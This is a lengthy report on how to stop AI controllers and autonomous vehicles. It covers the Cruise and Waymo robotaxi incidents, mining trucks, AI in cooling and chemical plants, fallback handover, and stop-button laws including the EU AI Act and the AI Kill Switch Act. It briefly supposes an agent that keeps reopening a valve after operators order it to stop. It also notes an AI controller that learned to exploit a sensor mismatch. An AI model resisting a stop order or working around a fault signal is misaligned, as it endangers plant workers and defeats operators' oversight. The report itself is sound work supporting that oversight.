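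Stopping the fleet took much longer than stopping the car. According to Koopman, the remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but Cruise's crisis team worked it out only early the next morning. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. An owner with many copies of an agent should decide in advance which events will stop all of them and who can give the order.

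### Many cars that stopped at once

Two years later, driverless cars in San Francisco caused trouble by stopping. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses and put out traffic lights. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that Waymo's robotaxis froze in the middle of rides. According to Fortune (2025), some stopped before intersections and others inside them, so other drivers had to swerve around them.

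Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's fleet in the city at about 1,000 cars, although it is unclear how many were on the road. Waymo suspended service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon. Tow truck operators said they spent hours removing cars. Republic World (2025) reported that the California Public Utilities Commission had told Reuters it was looking into the event. The evidence so far comes from news reports and the company, not from an official investigation.

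Waymo said afterwards that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. So many cars asked at once that the answers came late. Suppose 400 cars send a request at once and 20 people each need 30 seconds to answer one. Together they answer 40 requests a minute, so the last car waits ten minutes. On an ordinary day, when requests arrive one at a time, each car would wait 30 seconds.

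A company that tests its remote support only on ordinary days will therefore miss this problem. The power cut also affected the cellular network, so it both increased the demand for remote help and weakened the link that help depended on. An owner with one supervisor for 20 agents is similarly exposed to a network fault or a bad software update. Stop drills should include a case in which every agent needs attention at once.

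Stopping when the signal fails is a sound design for one robot in a fenced cell, but hundreds of cars stopping this way can block a city. Axios warns that after an earthquake or fire, the stopped cars could delay emergency crews. A better fallback would let a car that has lost contact finish crossing the intersection and park at the kerb, although pulling over was the wrong response in the Cruise collision.

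Whether a stopped vehicle should move depends on why it stopped. After a collision or any other unexplained contact, it should stay still until a person has checked. If it has only lost information and has a clear view of the road around it, it should move out of the way. The system has to distinguish these situations, which the Cruise car failed to do. If it cannot, the vehicle should stay still, and the company needs enough staff to reach it quickly.

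### Stopping haul trucks in a mine

Autonomous haul trucks carry ore on mine roads closed to the public. The mine's owner controls who uses these roads and can equip every vehicle on them, so stopping all the trucks at once is much more practical than it would be on city streets.

ISO 17757 is the international standard for these machines. The first edition, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), has separate clauses for all-stop and remote stop systems. Broadly, an all-stop halts every autonomous machine in the zone, and a remote stop lets someone halt a machine without climbing aboard. People who enter the zone often carry a portable transmitter for this purpose. The current edition, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), passed its latest review in 2024. According to BSI's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), which introduces the British version, a machine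 that meets the standard can remain in a safe state even if one of its positioning systems fails.

*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015) is a code of practice for mine owners. Courts may use the code, though it is not law, to judge what an owner could reasonably have done. Under the code, autonomous operations should be at least as safe as conventional ones, even when a truck loses contact with the control system. If part of the system fails, the system should shut down to a safe condition.

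The code gives no stopping time in seconds. Under the code, the builder should tell the mine operator how the system performs, including its response, so that the operator can use the figures in its safety plans. Stopping distance varies with load, slope and road surface.

Suppose a truck travelling at 40 km/h starts to brake two seconds after it loses the radio signal. It covers 22 metres before braking. If it brakes at 2 m/s² on level ground, it needs another 31 metres to stop, for a total of 53. On a ramp that falls by 10 percent, gravity cancels about half of the braking, so the truck needs 62 metres to brake and 84 in total. A shorter delay would shorten these distances, but as with the walking robot, a truck that moves between radio cells needs a time limit long enough to cover the switch. The department lists switching time as something to consider when planning a mine's network.

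An all-stop can also cause problems, since a truck that halts on a ramp can block an ambulance. The department warns that safe access during an emergency can be hard to establish, so its code calls for procedures to isolate all or part of the autonomous area as well as to shut down the machines. The code recommends regular drills with everyone on site. Rescue crews need a briefing from the autonomous mining team before they enter, and may need an escort. The code also lists the risk of restarting a vehicle remotely without knowing what is around it, which is close to what the Cruise car did by itself.

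If a moving machine fails to stop on command, the code requires the mine to report it to the regulator, whether the command came from the control room or from the machine's own controls. The mine does not have to report a stationary machine that fails to start. The owner of an AI agent could similarly log every failed stop command, even if the failure did no harm.

### A collision with a water cart

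A stop device helps only if someone realises in time that it is needed. PACE Today, an Australian trade publication, reports the findings on a collision between an autonomous haul truck and a manually driven water cart. The water cart's driver had minor injuries and the truck was badly damaged.

The mine had installed a display in the water cart that let drivers see the autonomous trucks' planned paths, but the driver did not know what the truck was about to do. Investigators also blamed inadequate procedures for managing changes when staff planned roads and assigned them in the control system.

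The mine needed a check on the road plan before the trucks began to follow it, and a warning that the driver would notice without looking at the screen. A faster brake or a better transmitter would not have corrected the plan. In New South Wales, another Australian state, the regulator NSW Resources has a guideline, *Autonomous mobile plant*, that describes a further layer of protection. Collision avoidance technology scans for vehicles and people and automatically makes the machine safe.

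An AI agent in a plant depends on similar records, such as valve lists, tank sizes and operating limits. If someone changes the pipework without updating the records, the agent may send a wrong command even though it is working as designed. Owners should check these records after every change to the plant. They can also have the agent's next commands appear on the operator's screen, with an audible alert for high-risk ones, so that the operator has a chance to stop a command before the equipment moves.

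## AI in charge of cooling plants and a distillation column

Temperatures and liquid levels in a large plant usually change over minutes, so a supervisor has more time to intervene than a driver or someone standing beside a robot. In 2018, Google announced that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling of several data centres. In 2022, a Japanese chemical plant put another system in control of a distillation column. Both are specialised controllers that adjust a fixed set of valves or setpoints. Unlike an agent built on a language model, they cannot write code, use other software or take on a new task. Most of the evidence about them comes from the companies that built or bought them.

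### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, announced a system that Google had developed with its AI laboratory, DeepMind. It recommended settings for the servers' cooling equipment, and data centre managers decided whether to follow each recommendation. Neural networks predicted the temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit. Google (2016) reported that cooling used 40 percent less energy in a live test.

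*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found the recommendations took too much effort and supervision to carry out. A system that proposes a change every five minutes makes 288 proposals a day, so an operator who spent one minute on each would need almost five hours. The operators asked for similar savings without the manual work, and Google let the system act directly. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported the change, based on Google's announcement. An owner who relies on human approval as a safeguard is likely to face the same pressure to drop it.

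Every five minutes, the newer system reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discards actions that it has little confidence in or that would break the operators' safety limits, then sends the best remaining ones from the cloud to the data centre. The local control system checks them against its own limits before carrying them out. This second check protects the site even if the cloud software goes wrong, as long as the AI cannot change the local limits.

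Operators can turn off AI control at any time, which returns the cooling to the site's conventional rules. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the site automatically switches to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state. They do not say how long either change takes, or how long the site waits for the cloud after losing contact with it.

Google kept the system within a narrower range of settings than it might have used, accepting smaller savings. Over nine months, the improvement on past performance grew from 12 to about 30 percent. The 30 percent and the earlier 40 percent come from different measures, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the narrower range reduced savings.

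It is unclear whether the 2018 system used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the rewards its actions bring. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as an example because no public primary source rules out predictive control, which chooses actions by forecasting their effects. The two methods can overlap. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) uses both terms for a separate Google system that regulates temperature and airflow on a server floor. Whether the controller experiments on live equipment matters more to a supervisor than which term applies.

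### A trial in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that did experiment, tested with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls. It ran the chillers, pumps and cooling towers that make cold water for air conditioning at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At both sites, a conventional controller normally follows fixed rules about which machines to run and at what settings.

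Every five minutes the AI reads 50 measurements and must choose its next command within one minute. It generates about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all within 59 fixed limits on its commands. Ten neural networks then predict what each combination would do over the next 15 minutes to energy use and to measurements, such as water temperatures, that are subject to 24 further limits. The AI rejects combinations that would break a limit and leaves a wider margin where the networks disagree.

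The AI usually picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement. In 5 percent of cycles, about 14 times a day, it tries a promising but less certain combination to learn from the result. An operator cannot easily tell these experiments from mistakes.

The building's management system ignored the AI until an operator flipped a switch. After that, the system checked each of the AI's commands and could change them. Control returned automatically to the conventional controller if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or if it produced no command because of a bug or conflicting limits. Google's team and Trane could also end AI control manually whenever a command worried them. Trane then had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume. This resembles the manual reset that the machinery standards require after an emergency stop.

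The AI and the conventional controller alternated days for three months at each site. In comparable weather and demand, the AI used 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the commercial complex. It saved less on hot, busy days, when the machines run close to capacity and there is little to optimise. It kept measurements within their limits about as often as the conventional controller. All the researchers worked for Google, DeepMind or Trane. The 2026 survey treats the trial as two field experiments, not as evidence of a lasting deployment.

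Luo and colleagues left out two hours of data after each handover so that one controller's effects would not distort the other's results. The two hours are a precaution, not a measured stop time, but a slow plant does keep responding to a controller's last commands after someone disconnects the controller.

The trial also revealed a fault that an ordinary accuracy test would have missed. Early versions of the AI predicted energy use well, but their predictions did not depend on the commands they issued. The conventional controller had rarely varied its settings, so the networks had little historical data from which to learn the effects of a change. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction moved as engineers expected.

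The AI also learned to ask a chiller for water at 47 °F when the limit in the shared supply pipe was 45 °F, because the chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the pipe's. This discovery is harder to judge. It saves energy if the pipe's thermometer is right. If that thermometer reads 2 °F too low, the water is too warm and the AI has learned to work around a mismatch that was a sign of the fault.

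### A distillation column that operators ran by hand

A distillation column separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. The column at Yokkaichi in Japan purifies butadiene, which is used to make synthetic rubber. JSR owned the plant until April 2022, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. Conventional automation could not keep the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat from elsewhere in the plant. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a conference report sponsored by Yokogawa, describes operators adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes.

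Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, trained its AI on a simulator of the plant in about 30 trials, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, a Chemical Processing article by a Yokogawa vice president. Engineers compared the AI's choices with past and live data. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The AI began moving the valves itself only after those six months, and it did so within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms stayed active, as did its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold.

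The first trial of direct control lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and ended when the plant closed for planned maintenance. Yokogawa (2022) reported that all the product met its specifications and that the AI needed monitoring but "basically, no human intervention".

Operators could stop the AI and return to the ordinary control system, but some hesitated. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. In a real fault, each call would have delayed the decision by minutes. Operators need authority to stop an AI without asking, and a clear signal for when to do so. The liquid level is a better signal than an unusual valve movement, which may be an improvement. Staff say the AI keeps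 the level within 5 percent of its target, so operators could stop it when the deviation is larger.

ENEOS Materials kept the AI running after the maintenance and formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the plant used 40 percent less steam than it had used to hold the level under manual control. According to an ENEOS manager, the AI had run for more than four years by the 2026 conference without problems in the model.

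No independent engineer has published measurements of these results. Yokogawa's own accounts are also hard to reconcile on one point. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa cites as a strength that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during maintenance, but in its later case study it describes a new version that took over in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Other owners' models may therefore need fresh checks when their plants change.

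### What companies have deployed since 2025

In October 2025, Aramco and Yokogawa announced that several AI agents were directly controlling the removal of acid gases at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Gas Processing News, *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*, 2025). The agents use the same reinforcement-learning method that controls the column at Yokkaichi and are not language models. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* describes a staged rollout that left the plant's interlocks intact, and reports preliminary savings of 10 to 15 percent in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases. The detailed evaluation was still under way when Hydrocarbon Engineering published *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*.

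Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, completed a trial of "AI-powered autonomous operations" with Honeywell in a live plant. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) includes the companies' estimates of possible savings but does not specify which commands the AI could send.

Other recent systems only advise operators. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that Evonik's models recommend settings at plants in Germany and Belgium, and that operators review the recommendations before changing anything. In a published study, Evonik's researchers linked the use of a dashboard based on one model to a 6 percent reduction in daily steam use. The company is now working on sending the models' results to the control system automatically, as Google did in 2018.

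At a TotalEnergies refinery in Texas, a Honeywell system warned operators of five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarms, according to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*. With 12 extra minutes, operators would notice a fault much sooner. But five events is a small sample, the average doesn't show how short the shortest warning was, and the article gives no count of false alarms.

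Language models have less authority in the systems companies have announced so far. Processing Magazine's *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (2026), a company release from December, describes agents that run simulation and planning software at a user's direction. Honeywell's platform for the Dangote refinery in Nigeria uses NVIDIA's Nemotron language models and recommends measures to engineers, according to Trend's *Honeywell AI Platform targets $60M in annual benefits at Dangote Refinery*. Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise plan agents for control-system monitoring, cybersecurity and energy saving, according to Chemical Processing's *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery*.

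None of these announcements describes a language model that moves a valve. This is weak evidence about what happens in practice, because a plant may have connected such a model without announcing it. None of the companies, including Google and Yokogawa, appears to have published a stop time in seconds for its AI.

### Why these plants can tolerate a slower stop

A large volume of water warms slowly. If the chillers stop while the building keeps giving off heat, the time until the water becomes too warm is roughly:

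**t = m × c × ΔT / P**

Here m is the mass of the water, c is its heat capacity (4.19 kJ per kilogram per °C), ΔT is the temperature rise it can tolerate and P is the heat flowing in. If a building gives off 1,000 kW into 100 cubic metres of water that can warm by 5 °C, the time to harm is 35 minutes. An alarm set for a rise of 3 °C sounds after 21 minutes. If an operator then takes five minutes to decide and a fallback controller takes five more to restore cooling, cooling resumes at minute 31, four minutes before the limit.

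With 10 cubic metres of water, the water reaches the limit after three and a half minutes. An AI that reads its sensors every five minutes might not have detected the change by then, so automatic protection has to act. The same is true of 100 cubic metres with ten times the heat, as there might be in a hall full of servers.

Limits on each command also help. At one of the sites in Luo and colleagues' trial, the AI could set the chilled water only between 40 and 52 °F (4 and 11 °C), and it could not switch off the last pump. The limits allowed all the chillers to be off, but fixed rules rather than the neural networks chose how many ran. Within such limits, a bad choice is more likely to waste energy or leave rooms warm than to damage equipment. Limiting how fast a setpoint may change can give more time to respond.

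One protective limit could delay recovery after operators disconnect the AI. In the trial, the AI could not switch chillers on and off more than once every two hours, to prevent frequent cycling. If a similar limit applied to the fallback controller, that controller might be unable to restart a chiller the AI had just stopped. In the example above, the water would be too warm long before the limit allowed a restart. Owners should check which limits stay in force after they disconnect an AI.

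People could run the Yokkaichi column by adjusting it every 15 minutes, although they also had to respond to sudden disturbances. That interval roughly indicates how fast the process changes, but not how soon it could cause harm. An agent built on a language model could safely be stopped as slowly as the column's AI controller only if it were limited to the same few commands.

### Handing over without a jolt

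A fallback controller can cause a new disturbance when it takes over. Suppose the AI is holding a cooling valve 70 percent open, while the idle conventional controller has calculated that it should be 40 percent open. If control switches directly, the valve jumps by 30 percentage points, which could trip other equipment while the operator is dealing with the original problem. Engineers call a handover without such a jump a bumpless transfer.

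Many conventional controllers calculate the valve opening as:

**u = K × e + I**

In this formula, u is the opening, e is the gap between the measured temperature and its target, and K sets how strongly the controller reacts to that gap. I is a running total that grows while the gap lasts. While the AI is in charge, the idle controller cannot close the gap, so its running total may grow far too high, a problem known as windup.

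To prevent windup, the idle controller continually adjusts I so that its output matches the valve's real position. If the valve is 70 percent open, K is 2 and the gap is 5 degrees, the first term is 10, so the controller sets I to 60. When it takes over, the valve stays where it is and then moves gradually. The target should also change gradually. If the AI has raised the water temperature to 10 °C and the fallback aims for 7 °C, the fallback should start from 10 and lower its target in steps.

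A gentle handover takes time, however, and it starts from the AI's last command. If the valve may move by only 2 percentage points a minute, going from 70 to 40 percent takes 15 minutes. The stop time should include those 15 minutes, even though the operator's screen may show the AI as disconnected immediately. If the AI has opened an inlet to a tank that is about to overflow, a gentle handover leaves the inlet open at first. The plant therefore needs a gentle handover for ordinary use and a process stop that overrides it in an emergency. Gamble and Gao list smooth transfer among Google's safety mechanisms but do not explain how the system treats a dangerous last command.

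### How a fallback decays

A controller that has stood idle for years may no longer suit the plant. Luo and colleagues found that chillers lose performance over months as deposits build up, and that sensors drift. Engineers also made several changes during the trial to the software that passes commands to the equipment. An AI that retrains every day, as theirs did, can adapt to such changes and so hide that the idle controller's rules no longer suit the plant.

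The trial avoided this problem because engineers had tuned the conventional controller beforehand and it ran the plant every second day. Over three months, that allows about 45 handovers from the AI, or fewer if there were pauses. In a permanent deployment, owners usually end this rotation to capture the full savings, but they can keep part of it and lose little. If the AI saves 13 percent, running the conventional controller one day in 30 reduces the saving to about 12.6 percent.

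Daily retraining also complicates the rule that each new model should get a full shutdown test, since nobody would shut a plant down every day. When deciding whether to deploy a new model, Luo and colleagues relied mainly on checks of how its predictions changed with each setting. An owner could use such checks for routine retraining, and repeat the shutdown test on a fixed schedule and whenever the AI's permitted commands or the stop path change.

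Staff at Yokkaichi describe the fallback as returning to normal operation, which means adjusting the two valves by hand because conventional automation never managed to run them. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, the AI has taken over about 140,000 adjustments in four years. Yokogawa counts the end of manual inputs as a benefit, and ENEOS managers cite the retirement of experienced staff as a reason to welcome AI. Both changes leave fewer people who have recently run the column by hand. One employee put the AI's reliability at 100 percent, and staff who are that confident have little reason to practise manual control.

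Neither company has published a measurement of how well operators can still do the job, so the loss of skill at this plant is a reasonable but unconfirmed concern. If the AI uses 40 percent less steam than people do, running the plant manually for one eight-hour shift a month to practice would raise steam use by less than 1 percent. With five crews, though, each would get a turn only every five months.

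A simpler automatic fallback would reduce the dependence on operators' skill. It could hold the column at a cautious setting that uses more steam than the AI would but keeps the level safe while operators take over. Between manual shifts, operators could practice on the simulator used to train the AI, rehearsing faults too risky to create in the real column.

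## What laws and official guidance require

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies written mainly to govern AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to be able to stop one. None of the seven sets a stop time in seconds or minutes. The survey leaves out rules for equipment that an AI might run, such as the offshore valve times and the ten-second handover for cars.

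| Law | Applies from | Who must act | What stops | Deadline for the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | December 2027 for the first high-risk systems | The provider builds in a stop, and the company using the system suspends it if it seems dangerous | The AI system | None |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | 2020 | Developers, providers and users, at a government agency's request | The AI system | None |
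| Korea, Framework Act on AI | January 2026 | The operator, on a minister's order after a breach | The service | None |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | March 2026 | Developers and providers after a serious incident, or when an agency requires it | The AI system | "Promptly" |
| China, rules on generative AI | August 2023 | The provider, or the regulator by order | Illegal content, or the service | "Promptly" for content |
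| China, rules on human-like AI | July 2026 | The provider, or the regulator by order | The service | None |
| California, AI Transparency Act | August 2026 | The provider | One licensee's use of the system | 96 hours |

The only deadline set in hours concerns labelling. A California provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has changed the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated.

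Korea's older law comes closest to an emergency stop. The head of any central government agency may ask a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister may only recommend that companies build in such a shutdown, so a company could receive a lawful request and have no way to carry it out. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole government and no dedicated body is responsible for it. The tank in the opening example overflows after twelve minutes, probably before an official would have heard about the fault.

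The other 33 texts either do not mention stopping or have no legal force on the point. For example, NIST's general framework for managing AI risk recommends that organisations have a way to deactivate a system that does not perform as intended, and make someone responsible for doing so. In April 2026 NIST published an early concept note for a version aimed at critical infrastructure, which creates no duty. Microsoft's 2022 internal standard comes closest to requiring a stop time, because Microsoft's developers must describe how to turn features off and how long the change takes to reach every device or server involved.

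### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, usually the companies that sell them, to enable a human overseer to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". As Perez points out, the Act does not define a safe state or explain how a system should reach one. It also sets no time limit for stopping.

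In the tank example, the agent's software could stop without error while the inlet stayed open. An owner should ask the provider what happens to the equipment when someone presses the stop button. The provider must describe its oversight measures in the instructions for use, and a buyer can ask the provider to include the stop time.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but it does not cover every agent in a plant. An agent that only reduces a chemical plant's energy use may fall outside the list, even if a wrong command could cause an accident.

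The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (2026), reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The company that uses the system must also monitor it and suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people. Perez objects that this leaves the decision to the regulated company, which relies on instructions the provider wrote and has no independent way to find the risks. A plant can partly solve this problem by using its own measurements. If a tank level or a pressure leaves its normal range, the operator can suspend the agent without knowing why the model went wrong.

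No public authority may stop a system itself. National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, and may give it up to 15 working days to comply. Providers have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. These deadlines are far too long to stop a first accident, though they may help prevent another.

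An owner can also become the provider without intending to. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, including the duty to build in a stop. For example, an owner might buy a high-risk system that only gives advice and connect it to the valves. If that counts as a substantial modification, the owner must supply the stop, even though another company still runs the model. The original provider must give the owner information and technical access, but mainly to help show that the system complies with the Act. The contract should therefore state what the original provider will do when the system has to stop.

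### The EU's rules for machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires most machines to have an emergency stop that ends the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. The regulation does not specify a time in seconds, so designers still have to work one out from standards and measurements, as they did for the humanoid robot cell.

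Autonomous mobile machines must also have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information from the machine, stop or start it, and move it to a safe position. The information must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need intervention. This requirement addresses the time it takes to notice a problem, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act leaves noticing largely to the overseer's own monitoring.

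When an AI agent controls a robot, the machinery rules cover stopping the process, and Article 14 covers interrupting the AI system. Complying with one does not guarantee compliance with the other, so the owner needs both stops whichever law applies to the machine's AI.

### What CISA and its partners advise

CISA and its partner agencies wrote their December 2025 guidance for plants and utilities, so it is more specific than the AI laws about how to run equipment without the AI. The guidance is voluntary and sets no time limit for stopping the AI. Besides the fallback and emergency procedures described earlier, it advises owners to set thresholds for returning the plant to conventional automation, for example when the AI's output falls below a required level of performance or safety.

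If an AI changes the control logic itself, CISA recommends using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to bring a person into the decision. It also recommends giving the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and other machines. If the agent has its own account, an operator can find every command it has sent and cancel the account without also stopping another system, such as the plant's scheduler.

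Some of the most useful advice is about contracts. CISA tells owners to ask whether a product can run on site without constant access to the internet or the vendor's cloud. The contract should state when the AI features can be turned off, and the operator should control whether they are on or off. The vendor should also disclose any sign that its AI can take inappropriate actions. These terms are much easier to negotiate before the plant depends on the product.

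CISA says that AI systems may be too slow for some plants and that timing requirements vary greatly by sector. It also says that international technical standards for AI mostly address office and business computing. An owner who follows the guidance therefore still has to calculate the time to harm and test whether the stop is fast enough.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US law on AI gives an authority the power to interrupt a running system. California and, from January 2027, New York require developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Perez notes that neither state's law specifies what the agency receiving a report should do with it. At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 sets up voluntary early access to new models, and the voluntary White House accord of September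 has no provision on stopping a running system.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would change this. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July. In early October it was still before a subcommittee, with Moran as its only co-sponsor.

The details below come from the U.S. House of Representatives draft of 13 July. The bill would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to do four things:

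- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account or pattern of use
- shut the system down

After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The draft sets no time limit for the stop itself. The company must preserve the model and its records, notify users and confirm that it has carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable".

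A chemical company that runs one agent in its own plant would not be covered, because it does not sell the system to others. An accident there could still trigger an order to the developer. One kind of serious incident is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Another is a loss of control, in which the AI pursues a goal nobody intended, for instance by acting against its operator's instructions in critical infrastructure.

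If an agent misread a tank level and the resulting spill killed three people, the incident would probably not qualify, because the agent was pursuing the goal it had been given. If the agent kept reopening the valve after the operator told it to stop, the incident might qualify even if nobody was hurt. In either case, the Secretary could act only after the incident, so the order would protect other plants rather than the one where it happened.

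The draft allows a limited response. The Secretary would have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing a model down or moving dependent work to a backup system. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The power to suspend a single account is useful too, because a fault in one plant seldom justifies switching off the model for everyone.

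In 2024, California's legislature passed a broader requirement in S.B. 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and all versions of it under their control, taking into account any disruption to critical infrastructure.

### When a provider withdraws a model

Governments and developers can cut off access to a model everywhere, and the plants that use it may get no warning. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to it and to the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Access returned in stages, with a global relaunch on 1 July, 19 days after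 the order.

Perez notes that the model and the program that acts on its output usually run on different companies' servers, so the program keeps running after such a withdrawal. As in the tank example, commands the program has already sent may still take effect, and the provider's engineers would have no way of knowing.

A plant that uses a remote model therefore needs to detect the loss itself. A timer like the watchdog in the humanoid robot cell can do this. If no valid answer arrives in time, the plant cancels the agent's pending commands and hands control to its conventional automation. The time limit depends on the process. A chilled-water system that takes 35 minutes to become too warm can wait a minute before switching over, but a vessel that could burst within a minute needs automatic protection that works whether or not the agent is connected.

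The fallback must also be able to run for weeks. Operators at Yokkaichi used to adjust their column about every 15 minutes. If a similar column lost its AI for 19 days, its operators would need to make about 1,800 rounds of adjustments, and the plant would need enough trained people on every shift to make them. The AI at Yokkaichi is a specialised controller, not one of the withdrawn models, but an owner who gave the same job to a remote language model would face this workload if the model were withdrawn for that long.

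Switching to another company's model would be quicker but risky, because the new model might respond differently to the same readings. The plant should run the full shutdown test first, as it would for a new version of the old model. An owner who wants a second model in reserve should test it in advance and repeat the test when either model changes.

A model can also become less capable while remaining available. According to Perez, Fable 5 diverted requests about chemistry, biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model. An agent in a chemical plant could plausibly have sent such requests during normal work. The agent's log should record which model answered each request, and the plant should switch to its fallback if an answer comes from a model the plant has not tested.

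The Kill Switch Act could make sudden withdrawals more common. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the government to reconsider an order, and the government would then have five days to decide. The order would stay in force during that time, and if the government did not respond, the request would be treated as refused. A plant might be without its model for a week even if the order was a mistake. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the bill raises concerns about business continuity.

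Running the model on the plant's own computers avoids most of this dependence, since a provider cannot withdraw the model by switching off a server. But the provider also cannot stop the agent in an emergency, so the plant's own stop becomes even more important.

Even when the model runs remotely, a plant's owner should not rely on the model's provider to stop the agent. An operator would have to reach the right person at the provider, prove their identity and explain the fault. The operator can cut the agent's access to the plant much faster, without affecting the provider's other customers.

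### Whether the law should set a time

The best argument for leaving stop times to engineers is that they vary widely between processes. The humanoid robot takes about a second to stop, while a seabed well may have 20 minutes to close its main valve. A single legal limit for both would be too long to be useful for the robot or too short for the well to meet. It could also cause accidents if owners made valves close faster to comply and the sudden stop in flow burst a pipe.

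A legal limit can also give false reassurance. If the law allowed 60 seconds to stop an agent, the owner of a tank that overflows in 40 could comply and still have a spill. Laws are slow to change as well. EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months, and AI models can change a great deal in that time.

Companies have a financial interest in keeping their systems running. Perez found that none of the policies of four leading developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, requires them to build in a way to stop a running model. A supporter of the Kill Switch Act quoted by Rep. Lieu's office argues that no law guarantees that developers could shut down their most powerful systems if they malfunctioned. Another supporter expects developers with reliable shutdown to win customers in higher-stakes markets. That incentive is probably not enough, since the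 four developers' policies don't already promise reliable shutdown.

A numerical limit is also easier to enforce. An inspector can time a valve against a 45-second limit, but would struggle to prove that an owner had failed to stop an agent "promptly". The offshore rules show that fixed times can work when the equipment is similar across sites and the regulator specifies when the clock starts, but AI agents control too many kinds of equipment for a single table of fixed times.

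The law could instead require every owner to calculate the time to harm for the worst command the agent may send, and to show by testing that the stop is fast enough. Inspectors would then have a number to check that suits the plant. The owner would still choose the assumptions behind the calculation, so someone independent should review them. A California order issued in September 2026 goes partway by asking for independent checks that a shutoff works.

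Some requirements do not need a numerical limit. Perez proposes that equipment controlled by an AI agent have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use to start a safe stop without a password or technical knowledge. In a chemical plant, that control would have to trigger the full shutdown sequence.

Perez also proposes a delay before certain actions become irreversible, so that someone has time to intervene. For example, a plant could wait two minutes before carrying out an agent's command to drain a tank, while an alarm alerts the operator. Emergency actions such as opening a blowdown valve would have to be exempt, since a two-minute wait could cause an accident.

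## The one-minute rule proposed for AI agents

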